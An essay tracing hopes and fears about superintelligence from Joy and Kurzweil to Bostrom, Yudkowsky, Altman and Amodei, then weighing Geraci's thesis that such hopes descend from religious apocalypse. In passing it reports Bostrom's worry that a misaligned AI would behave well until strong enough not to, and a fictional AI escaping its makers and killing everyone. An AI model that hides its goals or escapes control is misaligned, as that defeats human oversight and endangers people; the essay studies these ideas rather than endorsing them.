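Joy's argument depends less on superintelligence than these sources suggest. He worried about robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines because they might all copy themselves, so that one could become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Making a nuclear weapon also takes rare materials and a large organisation, but Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, so a small group or a single person could cause a catastrophe. He expected that by 2030 computers would be powerful enough for Kurzweil's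 and Moravec's plans. He called for "relinquishment", meaning giving up research in the most dangerous fields.

Replies came quickly. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, published on the transhumanist site Extropy.org in May 2000, accused Joy of ignoring people who had thought about these problems for years. Kurzweil (2000) was friendlier in *Promise and Peril*, agreeing that the dangers were real and noting that he had helped to bring them to Joy's attention. Joy had quoted him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which is compatible with a large chance of disaster. But Kurzweil disagreed with Joy about the remedy. He argued that banning whole fields would drive the work underground and leave it to terrorists and others with fewer scruples. He preferred narrow limits, such as a rule against machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

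Kurzweil offered computer viruses as a test case and put their damage at far less than a thousandth of the benefit people get from computers. This isn't very reassuring. Defenders usually learn about a computer virus after it has infected some machines, and they can recover from that, but they might not recover from a first failure to stop a sufficiently lethal pathogen. Kurzweil anticipated part of this objection and answered that people would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat.

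Kurzweil also described three stages he thought people often go through: wonder at what a technology could do, dread of its dangers, and acceptance of a careful course between the two. He took that course himself in a chapter on promise and peril in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he used Joy's abbreviation GNR, for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He forecast human-level machines by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, after which intelligence would spread outwards and the universe would "wake up". He wanted readers to stay alive until then, and had already co-written a health guide subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*.

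### Enthusiasts who became alarmed

In *The Artilect War* (2005), the hope of building godlike machines itself leads to disaster. Hugo de Garis wrote the book after spending years trying to build artificial brains. He expected people to split later this century into "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who would kill to prevent it. The resulting war, fought with the weapons of the time, would kill billions, perhaps before any such machine existed. De Garis wanted the public debate to start early, but he was openly a Cosmist and thought that building such machines might be worth the risk.

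As a teenager in 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote an essay, "Staring into the Singularity", urging people to reach the singularity as soon as possible. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to help build the machine that would bring it about. He assumed then that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. He gave up that assumption over the next few years, and in a series of autobiographical posts in 2008 he wrote that his earlier plan could have killed everyone.

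He kept nearly everything else. In both versions, a machine improves itself, rapidly becomes far more capable than people and determines the future. The sooner this happens the better if great intelligence brings good values with it, but if intelligence can serve any goal, almost any goal that nobody has carefully chosen could be fatal. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), said it wanted rational analysis, "not storytelling", and took care to distinguish this idea from films about robot revolts. It described the danger as indifference rather than malice, because an AI might put scarce resources that humans need to other uses.

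Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, gave the warning its academic form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He also supplied what Good's argument had lacked, a way to say when an explosion would happen:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve further. Once the system does most of the work itself, optimisation power grows as the system becomes more capable. An intelligence explosion follows unless recalcitrance grows about as fast, as it does in the example where each gain is half the one before. Bostrom thought a fast or moderately fast takeoff more likely than a slow one, but his formula could not confirm this, because such a machine did not yet exist and nobody had measured its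 recalcitrance.

Bostrom worried that the first system through might gain a decisive lead over everyone else, and that a system with the wrong goals would behave well until it was strong enough not to need to. He gave no date of his own but cited surveys of experts that put even odds on human-level AI by 2040. He also thought that if people solved the control problem first, the future could be almost unimaginably good and last for billions of years, so his book includes a promise as large as Kurzweil's along with the warning.

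Bostrom also told stories. He opened his book with a fable about sparrows who look for an owl chick to help them build their nests, but put off the question of how to tame an owl. Scientific American's review, *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, recommended the opening and closing chapters for their arguments, metaphors and fables, and said readers would come away "unsettled, if not downright frightened".

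### The companies and their critics, 2023 to 2026

Sam Altman praised Bostrom's book on his blog in early 2015 and called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Later that year he co-founded OpenAI. His later essays are much more optimistic. In "The Intelligence Age" (2024) he thought superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", and in "The Gentle Singularity" (2025) he wrote that the takeoff had already started. He said AI was speeding up AI research, which was an early form of the self-improving loop. He predicted that the 2030s would bring enormous abundance and that people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He called for solving the alignment problem first, then making superintelligence cheap and available to everyone. Altman published his warning before his optimistic essays, so Kurzweil's sequence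 of wonder followed by dread fits him less well than it fits Good and Yudkowsky.

In May 2023, between his early blog posts and his later essays, Altman signed the best-known extinction warning, along with Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic and many leading researchers. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote the 22-word statement, which began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and set that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the other texts in this history, it has no plot. It gives no mechanism, date or probability, and it doesn't say who should do what. People with incompatible accounts of the danger could all sign it, which made the list of names impressive, but the signatures don't show that they agreed on how AI might cause extinction.

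The investor Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that October. He listed "existential risk" among the ideas of an enemy campaign against technology, and argued that slowing AI down would let people die whom AI could have saved. Much of the text is a creed, with one sentence after another beginning "We believe". Andreessen named Kurzweil as one of its patron saints and wanted people to push technology forward deliberately to fulfill the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil described the law as a trend that would continue, but Andreessen treated it as something that opponents could obstruct and supporters had to defend. He denied being a utopian. He did not answer the argument that a superintelligence might have the wrong goals, and mostly treated the fear of AI as hostility to progress.

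In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei tried to describe the benefits of AI without sounding like a prophet. He disliked hearing company leaders talk as if they were leading their people to salvation, and thought that talk of uploaded minds and space travel put ordinary readers off. His "powerful AI" would be smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and would run as millions of fast copies, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 and, within the following five to ten years, might deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology. Amodei called this the "compressed 21st century", and Lockwood quotes both the prediction and the phrase in *From Machines of Loving Grace*.

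Amodei also challenged the idea of an instant singularity. Cells take time to grow, experiments often have to run one after another, and clinical trials need patients and permission. More intelligence doesn't remove these delays, at least at first, so the returns to it diminish. This is an argument for high recalcitrance in most of the world outside the computer, and against Vinge's suggestion that the old rules might vanish "in the blink of an eye". But governments would still have very little time to respond if the world changed completely in ten years.

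*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, is the best-known recent warning. Unlike Altman's essays, it predicts that superintelligence would lead to human extinction, but it gives no date. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies grow AI systems by training them and so cannot choose the goals that result. They believe a superintelligence with such goals would use the world's resources for something other than people. In the middle of the book, they tell a fictional story in which an AI called Sable escapes its makers and eventually kills everyone, and they say the details are only one way it might happen. They want an international treaty to stop the race, under which nobody could own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. They also hope that people with enhanced intelligence might one day solve the problem, an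 approach Vinge had considered in 1993 without finding it clearly safe.

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), rejected both that confidence and Andreessen's. He listed five dangers: AI systems acting on their own, terrorists using them, governments or companies seizing power with them, economic upheaval, and unforeseen indirect effects. He thought that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, and that the odds of getting through safely were good if people acted carefully. He called prophecies of doom unhelpful for the same reasons as prophecies of salvation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) led with the "real danger" of damage to civilisation. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, found the essay's remedies more valuable than its warnings.

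There is direct evidence that Joy's essay influenced Amodei, who says in a footnote that he read it when it was new and that it had "a profound impact" on him, though he found it too pessimistic and does not accept relinquishment. His section on terrorism takes its title, "A surprising and terrible empowerment", from a phrase of Joy's. Both essays also draw on the astronomer Carl Sagan. Joy quotes him on civilisations across the universe that either survive their own inventions or perish, and Amodei opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's *Contact* and closes by imagining the same test on thousands of worlds. Joy was writing in alarm at Kurzweil's utopia, so the warning from Amodei, who heads a company trying to build the technology he warns about, can be traced through Joy to Kurzweil.

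Amodei also criticized language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", though he named his section on disobedient AI after a line spoken by the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Developers train AI models on huge amounts of writing, including many stories in which AIs rebel. He suggested that these stories might shape a model's expectations about its own behavior and lead it to rebel. If he is right, the warnings could help cause what they describe, but he offered this as one possibility among several.

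### What the texts share and where they part

| Text | What drives the change | When | How it ends | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | Machines design better machines | Probably before 2000 | Survival, if the machine is docile | Build it early |
| Moravec (1978) | Cheap hardware, then competition | About 1988 | Machines inherit the universe | Welcome them |
| Vinge (1993) | Superhuman minds, by four routes | 2005–2030 | Unknowable, perhaps extinction | Influence how it starts |
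| Joy (2000) | Self-copying technologies | By about 2030 | Undecided | Give up dangerous research |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Accelerating returns | 2029 and 2045 | People merge with machines | Stay alive, manage the peril |
| De Garis (2005) | War over whether to build | Later this century | Billions dead | Debate it now |
| Bostrom (2014) | One system gains a decisive lead | No date of his own | Disaster unless controlled | Solve control first |
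| Extinction statement (2023) | Not stated | Not stated | Extinction, as a risk | Make it a global priority |
| Andreessen (2023) | Markets and technology | No date | Ever-growing abundance | Build faster |
| Amodei (2024) | AI speeds up research | 5–10 years after powerful AI | Most diseases defeated | Work for it, reduce the risks |
| Altman (2025) | AI speeds up AI research | Already begun | Abundance, ordinary life | Align it, then share it |
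| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Training yields unchosen goals | No date | Everyone dies | Stop by treaty |
| Amodei (2026) | Misuse or loss of control | Perhaps 1–2 years | Undecided, odds good | Targeted laws, chip controls |

Good's loop, or something close to it, appears in most of these texts, whether they end well or badly. It explains why hopeful and frightened writers often sound alike. If machines will soon improve faster than people can react, what people do beforehand matters enormously, and the result affects everyone, including those who had no say. Joy is a partial exception, since his catastrophe could start in any of several laboratories. In Altman's version, the turning point is so gentle that people might live through it without noticing.

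The similarity among the forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the forecasters read one another. Vinge's range ends at 2030, the date Joy gave, but Vinge relied on Moravec's hardware curve, and Joy was asking when computers would be fast enough for Moravec's and Kurzweil's plans. Amodei's reasons for expecting powerful AI soon are newer and partly independent, because he relies on the measured improvement of AI systems as companies train them with more computing power.

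These writers disagree mainly about Good's condition that the machine be kept under control. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares think control is a separate problem that people have to solve before the machine exists. Moravec didn't mind losing control, since he regarded the machines as our descendants. Kurzweil expected people to merge with the machines, which would leave no separate party to control. Altman and Amodei think companies can solve the problem while they build, but this is a claim about engineering that their essays can't settle.

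They also disagree about who can still choose to stop. The argument that "if we don't, someone else will" appears in Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil, Good's late notes and Amodei, who thinks authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped. It fits both stories, since Good despaired over it and Kurzweil used it to justify proceeding. Joy replied that the United States gave up biological weapons without waiting for anyone else, and that an international convention followed in 1972. His example is less reassuring than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. The precedent still shows that a great power can give up a dangerous technology, but also why Yudkowsky and Soares want inspectors to count AI chips.

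## Robert Geraci's view: religious hope in scientific form

Moravec and Kurzweil promise eternal life, the resurrection of the dead and a universe full of mind, though they do not base their forecasts on God. Robert Geraci thinks these promises look religious because they come from religion. He argued this in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), an article in the *Journal of the American Academy of Religion*, and expanded it in a 2010 book of the same title. Later that year he examined the ideas' place in public life in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), published in the journal *Zygon*.

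Geraci argues that popular books on robotics share the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, that they do so because apocalyptic beliefs pervade Western culture, and that the books shape what the public, engineers and governments expect of machines. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. Readers can check the first by comparing the texts. To support the second, Geraci has to explain how these beliefs got from first-century Judaea to a robotics laboratory in Pittsburgh. Showing that the books influence the public requires surveys or interviews.

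Geraci doesn't offer this as a refutation, and in *Religion among Robots* (2024) he writes that he neither supports nor rejects "either the old or the new forms of immortal salvation". He is less neutral in *Engineering Prophecies*, where he remarks that prophecies of apocalypse have a poor record of coming true, and that the leap from robots that can navigate their surroundings to godlike machines is bigger than enthusiasts admit.

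### Old marks in new books

Jews and Christians wrote the classic apocalypses between the second century BCE and the first century CE, under Greek and then Roman rule. Geraci finds three features in them: alienation from the present world, the expectation of a heavenly new one, and purified bodies for the faithful who will live in it.

The alienation comes from a sense that evil is winning. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, an excerpt from a later book, Geraci quotes the complaint of the righteous in 1 Enoch: "We hoped to be the head and have become the tail". In 4 Ezra, a Jewish text written after the Romans destroyed the Temple in 70 CE, Ezra asks God whether the people of Babylon, meaning Rome, behave any better than the people they rule.

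In Geraci's reading, Moravec and Kurzweil give the body the role that evil has in religious apocalypses. They divide a person into a valuable mind and a body that holds it back. They object that people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades, and they believe that no creature made of protein will ever think as well as a machine could. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of a person's death, which supports Geraci's view that both writers value people mainly for their minds.

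The second mark is the new world. Isaiah had already promised new heavens and a new earth, but Geraci takes this as a metaphor. In 1 Enoch and Revelation, the old heaven literally passes away, and in 4 Ezra God made two worlds. In Apocalyptic AI, the new world is cyberspace, where intelligent machines and uploaded people will live together, and which will eventually absorb everything else. Moravec expected robots to spread physically through the universe and leave a "subtler world" of thought behind them, and Kurzweil wrote that dumb matter would turn into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence".

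People must be transformed before they can enter the new world. Paul tells the Corinthians that flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God, and that the dead will rise imperishable. In 4 Ezra, the faces of the righteous will shine like the sun. For Moravec and Kurzweil, uploading provides this transformation. The mind first moves into a robot, and later it may need no physical body of its own because, as Kurzweil put it, "a virtual body will do just fine" in simulated surroundings.

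Both men also expect machines to bring back the dead. They reason that a person is a pattern in the brain, not the matter that carries it, so a good enough copy of the pattern is the person. A powerful enough computer could then simulate people who died long ago. Kurzweil has kept boxes of his father's papers in the hope of bringing him back this way.

Ancient believers trusted the timetable because God had fixed it, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil trust evolution and the exponential improvement of computers. De Garis wondered whether the laws of physics might lead to such machines. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that paradise arrives in two stages in both the religious and the technological versions. In Revelation, Christ reigns for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem comes down from heaven. In Moravec's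 account, robots first support people in a "comfortable tribalism", which Geraci likens to Eden, before software replaces biological life.

The parallel is impressive, but it is weakest on the subject of the body. Geraci himself notes that most ancient believers objected only to the bodies sinful people live in, not to bodies in general. Paul wanted a better body, whereas Kurzweil can imagine doing without a physical one, which is closer to Plato's view. Moravec and Kurzweil also leave out judgement. In Revelation, the martyrs ask how long God will wait to avenge their blood, and the wicked end in a lake of fire. The modern version keeps the same plot if mortality takes the place of evil, but it lacks the demand for justice that drove much of the ancient writing.

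Some of the authors Geraci groups with them fit less well. The engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies, and the writer David Levy doesn't say whether people will upload themselves. Kurzweil, by contrast, is open about the religious side of his work. He describes it as a "spiritual quest" and has written of the need for a new religion. Geraci credits him for this honesty, which he thinks commentators often miss.

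### What the engineers had heard of it

Moravec worked for years at Carnegie Mellon University, so its Robotics Institute was an obvious place to look for believers. When Geraci visited, many of the people he met told him they were discussing these ideas for the first time. Many of the older professors had known Moravec or read *Mind Children*. Most of the graduate students had arrived after Moravec left, though quite a few knew the promises from science fiction.

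Geraci found it odd that the apocalyptic imagination was inconspicuous "despite permeating many robotics communities". A simpler explanation is that it hadn't spread very far in this community. He readily accepts that engineers can build a firefighting robot without a theory of immortality.

He also surveyed robotics enthusiasts through a questionnaire promoted by the hobby website robots.net. Thirty per cent had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book, usually by Moravec or Kurzweil, which is a large share for speculative popular science. But people who answer a questionnaire promoted on a robotics site are probably keener than most hobbyists, and the *Zygon* paper gives no sample size. Reading such a book also doesn't imply believing it; Joy, for example, was frightened by what he read in Kurzweil.

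Geraci counts even hostile attention as a sign of influence. In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine with a circulation of more than 385,000, published a special report on the singularity. Most contributors agreed with Moravec and Kurzweil that the brain is a kind of computer and that a machine could in principle equal it. Almost all of them thought this was at least centuries away, and some objected to any talk of a singularity. Only two essays, by Vinge and the economist Robin Hanson, opposed this skepticism. Geraci concluded that scientists and engineers took the movement seriously, which is true in the sense that they thought it worth rejecting. "Centuries" now looks like a bad forecast, but most of the contributors were still skeptics in 2008.

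Geraci's most dramatic evidence is Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found on a NASA site in California with money from Google. More than 1,200 people applied for 40 places on its first graduate programme. Oliver Krüger, a scholar of religion at the University of Fribourg, objects that it isn't really a university and has nothing to do with the singularity, since it sells workshops and consulting to business leaders and company founders. Applicants may also have wanted a well-connected course in California without wanting to live for ever.

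Computer scientists may have been keener on Apocalyptic AI than roboticists. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, complained that singularity books were as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops, though this was a jibe at colleagues rather than a measurement. Together, this evidence shows that many technical people had heard of Apocalyptic AI by 2010, but not how many hoped for it or whether that hope affected what they built.

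### Japan, India and the trouble with national religions

If Christianity explains the wish to leave the body for a machine, people in a country with other religions should imagine robots differently. Geraci's test case is Japan. In Shinto, Japan's indigenous tradition, *kami* is a sacred power that people may find in trees, rocks, rivers and things they have made. Japanese Buddhism also gives objects a place in salvation. Geraci argues that these beliefs make it easy to welcome robots into human society, so people have no need to escape into a society of robots.

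Geraci gives several examples from Japan. In 1928, the biologist Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton for the celebration of Emperor Hirohito's accession, and it looked so much like a Buddhist statue that some people prayed to it. When factories began to install industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have "the buddha-nature within them", meaning the potential for buddhahood.

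In the *Zygon* paper, Geraci warns readers not to read too much into that last remark. Mori thought the Buddha-nature was in everything and denied that anyone could be sure a robot would ever become conscious. By 2024, Geraci was describing Mori as the first roboticist to declare that a robot could attain enlightenment, and he did not repeat the warning.

Explaining a nation's attitudes by its religion is open to several objections. Few Japanese people would call themselves Shintoists. Geraci answers that people can absorb religious ideas without recognising them as religious, which is plausible but very hard to disprove. He also relies on rituals and on remarks by roboticists, but to support the comparison he needs evidence that ordinary Japanese people feel differently about robots than ordinary Americans do.

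Geraci has since accepted a further objection from scholars of Japanese robotics. In 2024 he wrote that Japan's reputation as the "robot nation" is not "magically inherent in the Japanese psyche". Policymakers, scientists and companies worked hard to create it, in a country with an ageing population and an industry that wanted recognition abroad. Talk of robots with souls was useful to them. When the head of a robotics association tells a reporter that in Japan all objects have a soul, he may be describing his culture or advertising it. Geraci still thinks Japan's religious background made the story possible, since officials elsewhere could not have told it so easily.

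Some of Geraci's own examples do not fit a division by nation. The Dalai Lama once said that consciousness might be reborn in a computer, and a Thai philosopher has argued that a robot could become enlightened, so the relevant influence may be Buddhist doctrine more than anything specifically Japanese. American soldiers have given commendations to robots destroyed in action. Priests at the Kōdaiji temple in Kyoto regard a preaching robot called Mindar as an incarnation of the bodhisattva Kannon, but some visitors do not experience it that way.

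Geraci admitted in 2010 that scholars had no idea how India's religious traditions might affect robotics there. He later studied the question himself, first in work on Hinduism and science and then in *Futures of Artificial Intelligence*, which compares India with the United States. He now says that Americans have exported Apocalyptic AI to other countries. If engineers in India can pick up the hope from books, films and American companies, then people don't need a Christian upbringing to share it, and a country's religion is a poor guide to who will. The hope could still be Christian in origin, however.

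### Likeness and descent

Moravec and Kurzweil may resemble the ancient authors simply because they wanted the same things. Geraci's own 2024 article gives the best reason to take this possibility seriously. It describes a theory by the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge, who held that people look for someone who can trade them what they lack. Nobody on earth can supply immortality, they argued, so people invented gods who could. Geraci adds that when divine promises stop convincing people, some of them will look to science for the same goods. He grants that the theory "may be wildly inaccurate" but says it explains present behaviour perfectly.

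If it does, though, it weakens the case that these ideas descend from religion. Most people want to avoid death and to see their dead parents again. Someone with those wishes and a powerful computer could come up with uploading and digital resurrection without drawing on the Book of Revelation.

Geraci replies in effect that the apocalyptic outlook is so strong in America that it persists among people who have left religion. They could plausibly have absorbed it from a religious upbringing. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded, 84 per cent of those who answered the question held no religious views, but only about 30 per cent came from families without religion. Much the same is probably true of other groups of Western atheists, however, including those with no interest in uploading. Kurzweil's childhood gives the argument little support, because his parents,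 Jewish refugees from Austria, brought him up in the Unitarian church, a liberal denomination that doesn't preach an imminent end of the world.

A better test is to find where the old and new texts differ and see who else shares the new version. Krüger finds much closer parallels in *The Singularity is near!* (2021) and in his longer studies. He accepts that the enthusiasts use Christian motifs, but he thinks the likeness between uploading and heaven is a little banal. He is more interested in their view of history. The idea that progress follows a law and keeps accelerating was common among Enlightenment thinkers such as Condorcet, Adam Smith and Kant. Krüger also sees a version of the American frontier in the singularity, as a boundary that exists to be crossed.

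Kurzweil's view of history is closer to Condorcet's than to that of John of Patmos, the author of Revelation. In Revelation, things get worse until God intervenes. Kurzweil and Condorcet both thought that people make things better at an accelerating pace, and Condorcet expected medicine to lengthen human life with no limit that anyone could specify.

Krüger also finds a more direct link to religion through Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist. In the first half of the twentieth century, Teilhard taught that evolution proceeds from matter to life to mind, and finally to a union of all minds at what he called the Omega Point. The physicist Frank Tipler took over the term, predicted that computers would resurrect everyone at the end of the universe, and identified the Omega Point with God. Krüger observes that the first three and the last of Kurzweil's six stages of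 evolution match Teilhard's, although Kurzweil doesn't say where he got them. This is better evidence of borrowing than most of Geraci's parallels, because a shared sequence of stages is more distinctive than a shared dislike of death. *The Singularity*, an essay in the journal *Cosmos and History*, proposes another lineage, in which the Christian idea that people may become divine reaches Kurzweil through Luther and Hegel.

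The German philosopher Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the belief in progress was secularised Christian eschatology, and that the modern age had taken its central idea from the religion it claimed to have left. The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, prefers Hans Blumenberg's reply from the 1960s. Blumenberg thought people formed the idea of progress from their own accumulating discoveries, after the world had not ended as predicted. But in his account, Christianity had taught them to expect an answer to the question of where history was going. When the Christian answer lost credibility, people still asked the question, and they stretched the idea of progress to answer it.

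Blumenberg's account fits Kurzweil rather well. Kurzweil's charts of falling computer prices owe nothing to the Book of Revelation, and anyone can check them. His claim that the universe will wake up goes far beyond the charts. It answers a question about the purpose of the cosmos, which doesn't come from engineering and which he probably inherited from Christianity, if he inherited anything from it.

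Syed Mustafa Ali, who teaches computing at the Open University in Britain, thinks Geraci left out an important part of the history. In *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"* (2019), Ali objects to Geraci's phrase "our traditionally religious concerns" because it treats the history of Christian Europe as everyone's. He also notes that Geraci passes over Joachim of Fiore, a central figure for Noble. Joachim cast the Muslim ruler Saladin as an Antichrist, and Columbus, who shared Joachim's outlook, hoped to free Jerusalem from the infidels. The religious tradition behind these hopes for AI therefore included hostility to Muslims. Geraci and Robinson, who published the essay, called it a "powerful remonstrance".

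Ali also suggests that Apocalyptic AI and the talk of existential risk are a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for preserving white dominance. One of his reasons is that the people involved are overwhelmingly white, Western and male. This is a fair complaint about whose future gets discussed, but it can't show what purpose the ideas serve. He also treats the hope and the fear as one thing, while Geraci's definitions give a reason to keep them apart.

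### Warnings that promise no new world

Geraci says that Hollywood films about the end of the world are "more correctly 'eschatological'" than apocalyptic, because nothing better follows the disaster. He stresses that ancient believers were optimists at heart. Extinction warnings aren't apocalyptic in this sense either, since they include no heavenly world or purified bodies. They usually lack the alienation too, because people who warn of extinction mostly want to keep the world they have. Moynihan, who has written a history of the idea of human extinction, makes the same distinction. In an apocalypse, the moral order of the universe finally prevails, but after an extinction the universe carries on with nobody in it to care about right and wrong, which he calls "only the ending of sense". Anders had said something similar about the nuclear bomb.

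Bostrom and Yudkowsky warn of disaster from AI, but both also expect a vastly better future if somebody solves the problem of controlling it. That hope has the religious features Geraci describes, and his thesis can explain why they find such a future attractive. It does little to explain their reasons for thinking that a machine with the wrong goals would kill people.

Moynihan nevertheless finds religious parallels among people who worry about AI too. Late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham imagined a God whose absolute power no moral rule could limit, and Moynihan compares this God to a superintelligence that doesn't share human values. He traces the dispute between those who want to slow AI down and those who want to speed it up to an old Christian ambivalence about perfection, which was supposed to come only with death. In the fourth century Gregory of Nyssa warned against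 reaching it too quickly, while the medieval Brethren of the Free Spirit tried to reach it sooner by abandoning moral restraint.

These parallels are entertaining, but there are now too many of them to be convincing. Christians have argued for two thousand years, and their writings contain a precedent for almost any attitude to a powerful being. If hope, fear and the disagreement between hopeful and fearful people all count as signs of Christian ancestry, it is hard to say what would count against it. Moynihan himself thinks the risks are real, and takes the parallels as a reason to watch for distortion rather than to dismiss the warnings.

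One fear about AI is clearly religious in form. In 2010, a member of LessWrong called Roko proposed that a future superintelligence, built to do as much good as possible, might punish everyone who had known it was possible and failed to help create it. It could simulate them, even after their deaths, and torment the copies. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea, which became known as "Roko's basilisk", and said that the post had psychologically harmed some readers. Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and AI, reports that some members said they had heard the idea in Sunday school, while others compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for being wrong is so large. The idea includes the divine judgement that is missing from Moravec's and Kurzweil's visions. But it is a story about hell, in which the machine has to keep its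 victims in existence, so we can learn little from it about the fear that everyone will simply die.

Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, also call AI a millenarian project, but their reason is that human-level machines always seem to lie in the future. Krüger makes a similar point, citing Bostrom's observation that forecasters have kept the date about twenty years away since the 1940s. This receding date does resemble the history of failed prophecy, but the argument is weaker now that the dates in the *AI 2027* group's latest forecasts are only about a year away. It will soon be clear whether those dates recede too.

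### Religion as a way of talking and a way of living

Singler mostly studies what people say and do rather than ancient texts. At a two-day transhumanist conference in Britain, she heard a speaker argue that people have a duty to abolish suffering by redesigning the human mind. In a session for newcomers, she suggested that the group's talk of an ultimate good sounded rather like talk of God, which the members strongly denied. Singler thinks they may have drawn on religious language without realising it, but their denial is also evidence, and a scholar who finds religion in what atheists say has to explain why her interpretation is better than theirs. According to Geraci and Robinson, she concludes more broadly that anxiety underlies both the hopes and the fears.

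Singler's best-known paper, *Blessed by the algorithm* (2020), is about a phrase used as a joke, or something close to one. In March 2018 Keith Coleman, a vice-president at Twitter, reported that a driver for the taxi company Lyft had told someone it had been a great day: "I've been blessed by the algorithm." Singler collected 181 tweets containing the phrase, the earliest from 2014, and sorted them into seven types. People felt blessed when a video found an audience, when a music service guessed their taste or when an app sent them work. By her counts, only 26 of the tweets contained anything religious beyond the phrase itself, such as a prayer or an altar. She also found seven people described as cursed by the algorithm.

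Singler argues that parody and metaphor can become established. Her earlier study of Jediism, the religion that began with *Star Wars* fans, found that online jokes and conversations could give a new movement a tradition to refer back to. She acknowledges that the number of tweets is tiny, and she doesn't claim that the phrase is spreading or changing what anybody believes about AI.

The tweets also fit poorly with a simple theory of inheritance. Several of the writers thanked the "algorithm gods", although most of them presumably live in countries where religion usually means one God. Singler suggests that the technology itself prompted the plural, since every platform has its own algorithm. She is wary of saying that AI has filled a space left by God, because that assumes religion has steadily retreated and that people turn to it only out of need. Farsight's interview with her, *Deus in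 Machina*, introduces the subject in similar terms, describing how people use familiar symbols to explain something new. That claim is more modest than Geraci's, and the evidence for it is better.

Some people borrow openly from religion. Giulio Prisco, a founder of the Turing Church, wants to "hack religion" and use existing faiths as "viral vectors" for new spiritual ideas based on science. He expects our descendants to become godlike and resurrect the dead, and he draws on Mormon teaching about people becoming gods. But many transhumanists dislike such religious language. One of them, Mitchell Howe, discussing an imagined AI that would run the world's affairs, pointed out that it would not want worship and would take orders from mortals, which would make it unlike most gods.

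Whether transhumanism is a religion depends on the definition of religion. Geraci says it is, using the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Scholars with similarly broad definitions have found religion in professional sport and the marketing of Coca-Cola. Krüger describes many of the same parallels as Geraci but declines to call the movement a religion.

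Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, applies the word "religion" far more widely. In *Tech Agnostic* (2024), he argues that technology has become the most powerful religion in the world. He says it has doctrines, promises of heaven and hell, and rituals such as the constant checking of phones, and that the industry treats its critics as heretics. His argument doesn't depend on technologists having inherited their ideas from religion, since a company could come to do what a church does even if nobody in it had heard of the Book of Revelation. The believers he describes include people who have no opinion about uploading. Geraci has moved some way towards this view. In an endorsement for Coeckelbergh's *Artificial Religion*, he wrote that "the religion of artificial intelligence" is among the main forces in the culture of this century.

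The claim that technology functions as a religion needs evidence that technology does what religions do for people. Churches help people bury their dead, raise their children and find company, but a phone that someone picks up a hundred times a day may do none of these things. Epstein is more convincing about trust, because companies do ask the public to accept large promises that nobody can yet check. He recommends agnosticism, which means withholding belief until there is evidence for those promises. A reader could apply that advice to Kurzweil's date of 2045 without deciding whether technology is a religion.

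## The view that both stories serve AI companies

Many critics of the AI industry think that utopian promises and extinction warnings both serve AI companies. They point out that companies raise money on promises of abundance and gain importance from talk of extinction. These critics don't much care whether Kurzweil owes anything to the Book of Revelation, since a story can be useful to the people who tell it whatever its origin.

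### The case in five steps

At its strongest, the case runs like this:

1. Both stories describe AI as immensely powerful. Nobody expects a better spreadsheet to cure cancer or wipe out humanity.
2. People who believe in that power invest in the companies, go to work for them and defer to their executives.
3. Both stories make the technology sound inevitable, so the only question left is who builds it first.
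4. If a dangerous technology is coming anyway, the people who understand it and admit to being worried look like its natural guardians.
5. Talk of salvation and extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now, and from the people responsible for it.

Step 1 is about the content of the stories, and most of the texts from Good to Amodei support it. The other steps are mainly claims about effects, which could be true even if every executive were sincere. Critics often move from these to the further claim that companies tell the stories to attract investors or change the subject, although evidence of motive is harder to get. Step 4 also involves motive, but in a different way, because the danger gives people a reason to build the technology, and they may honestly believe in that reason.

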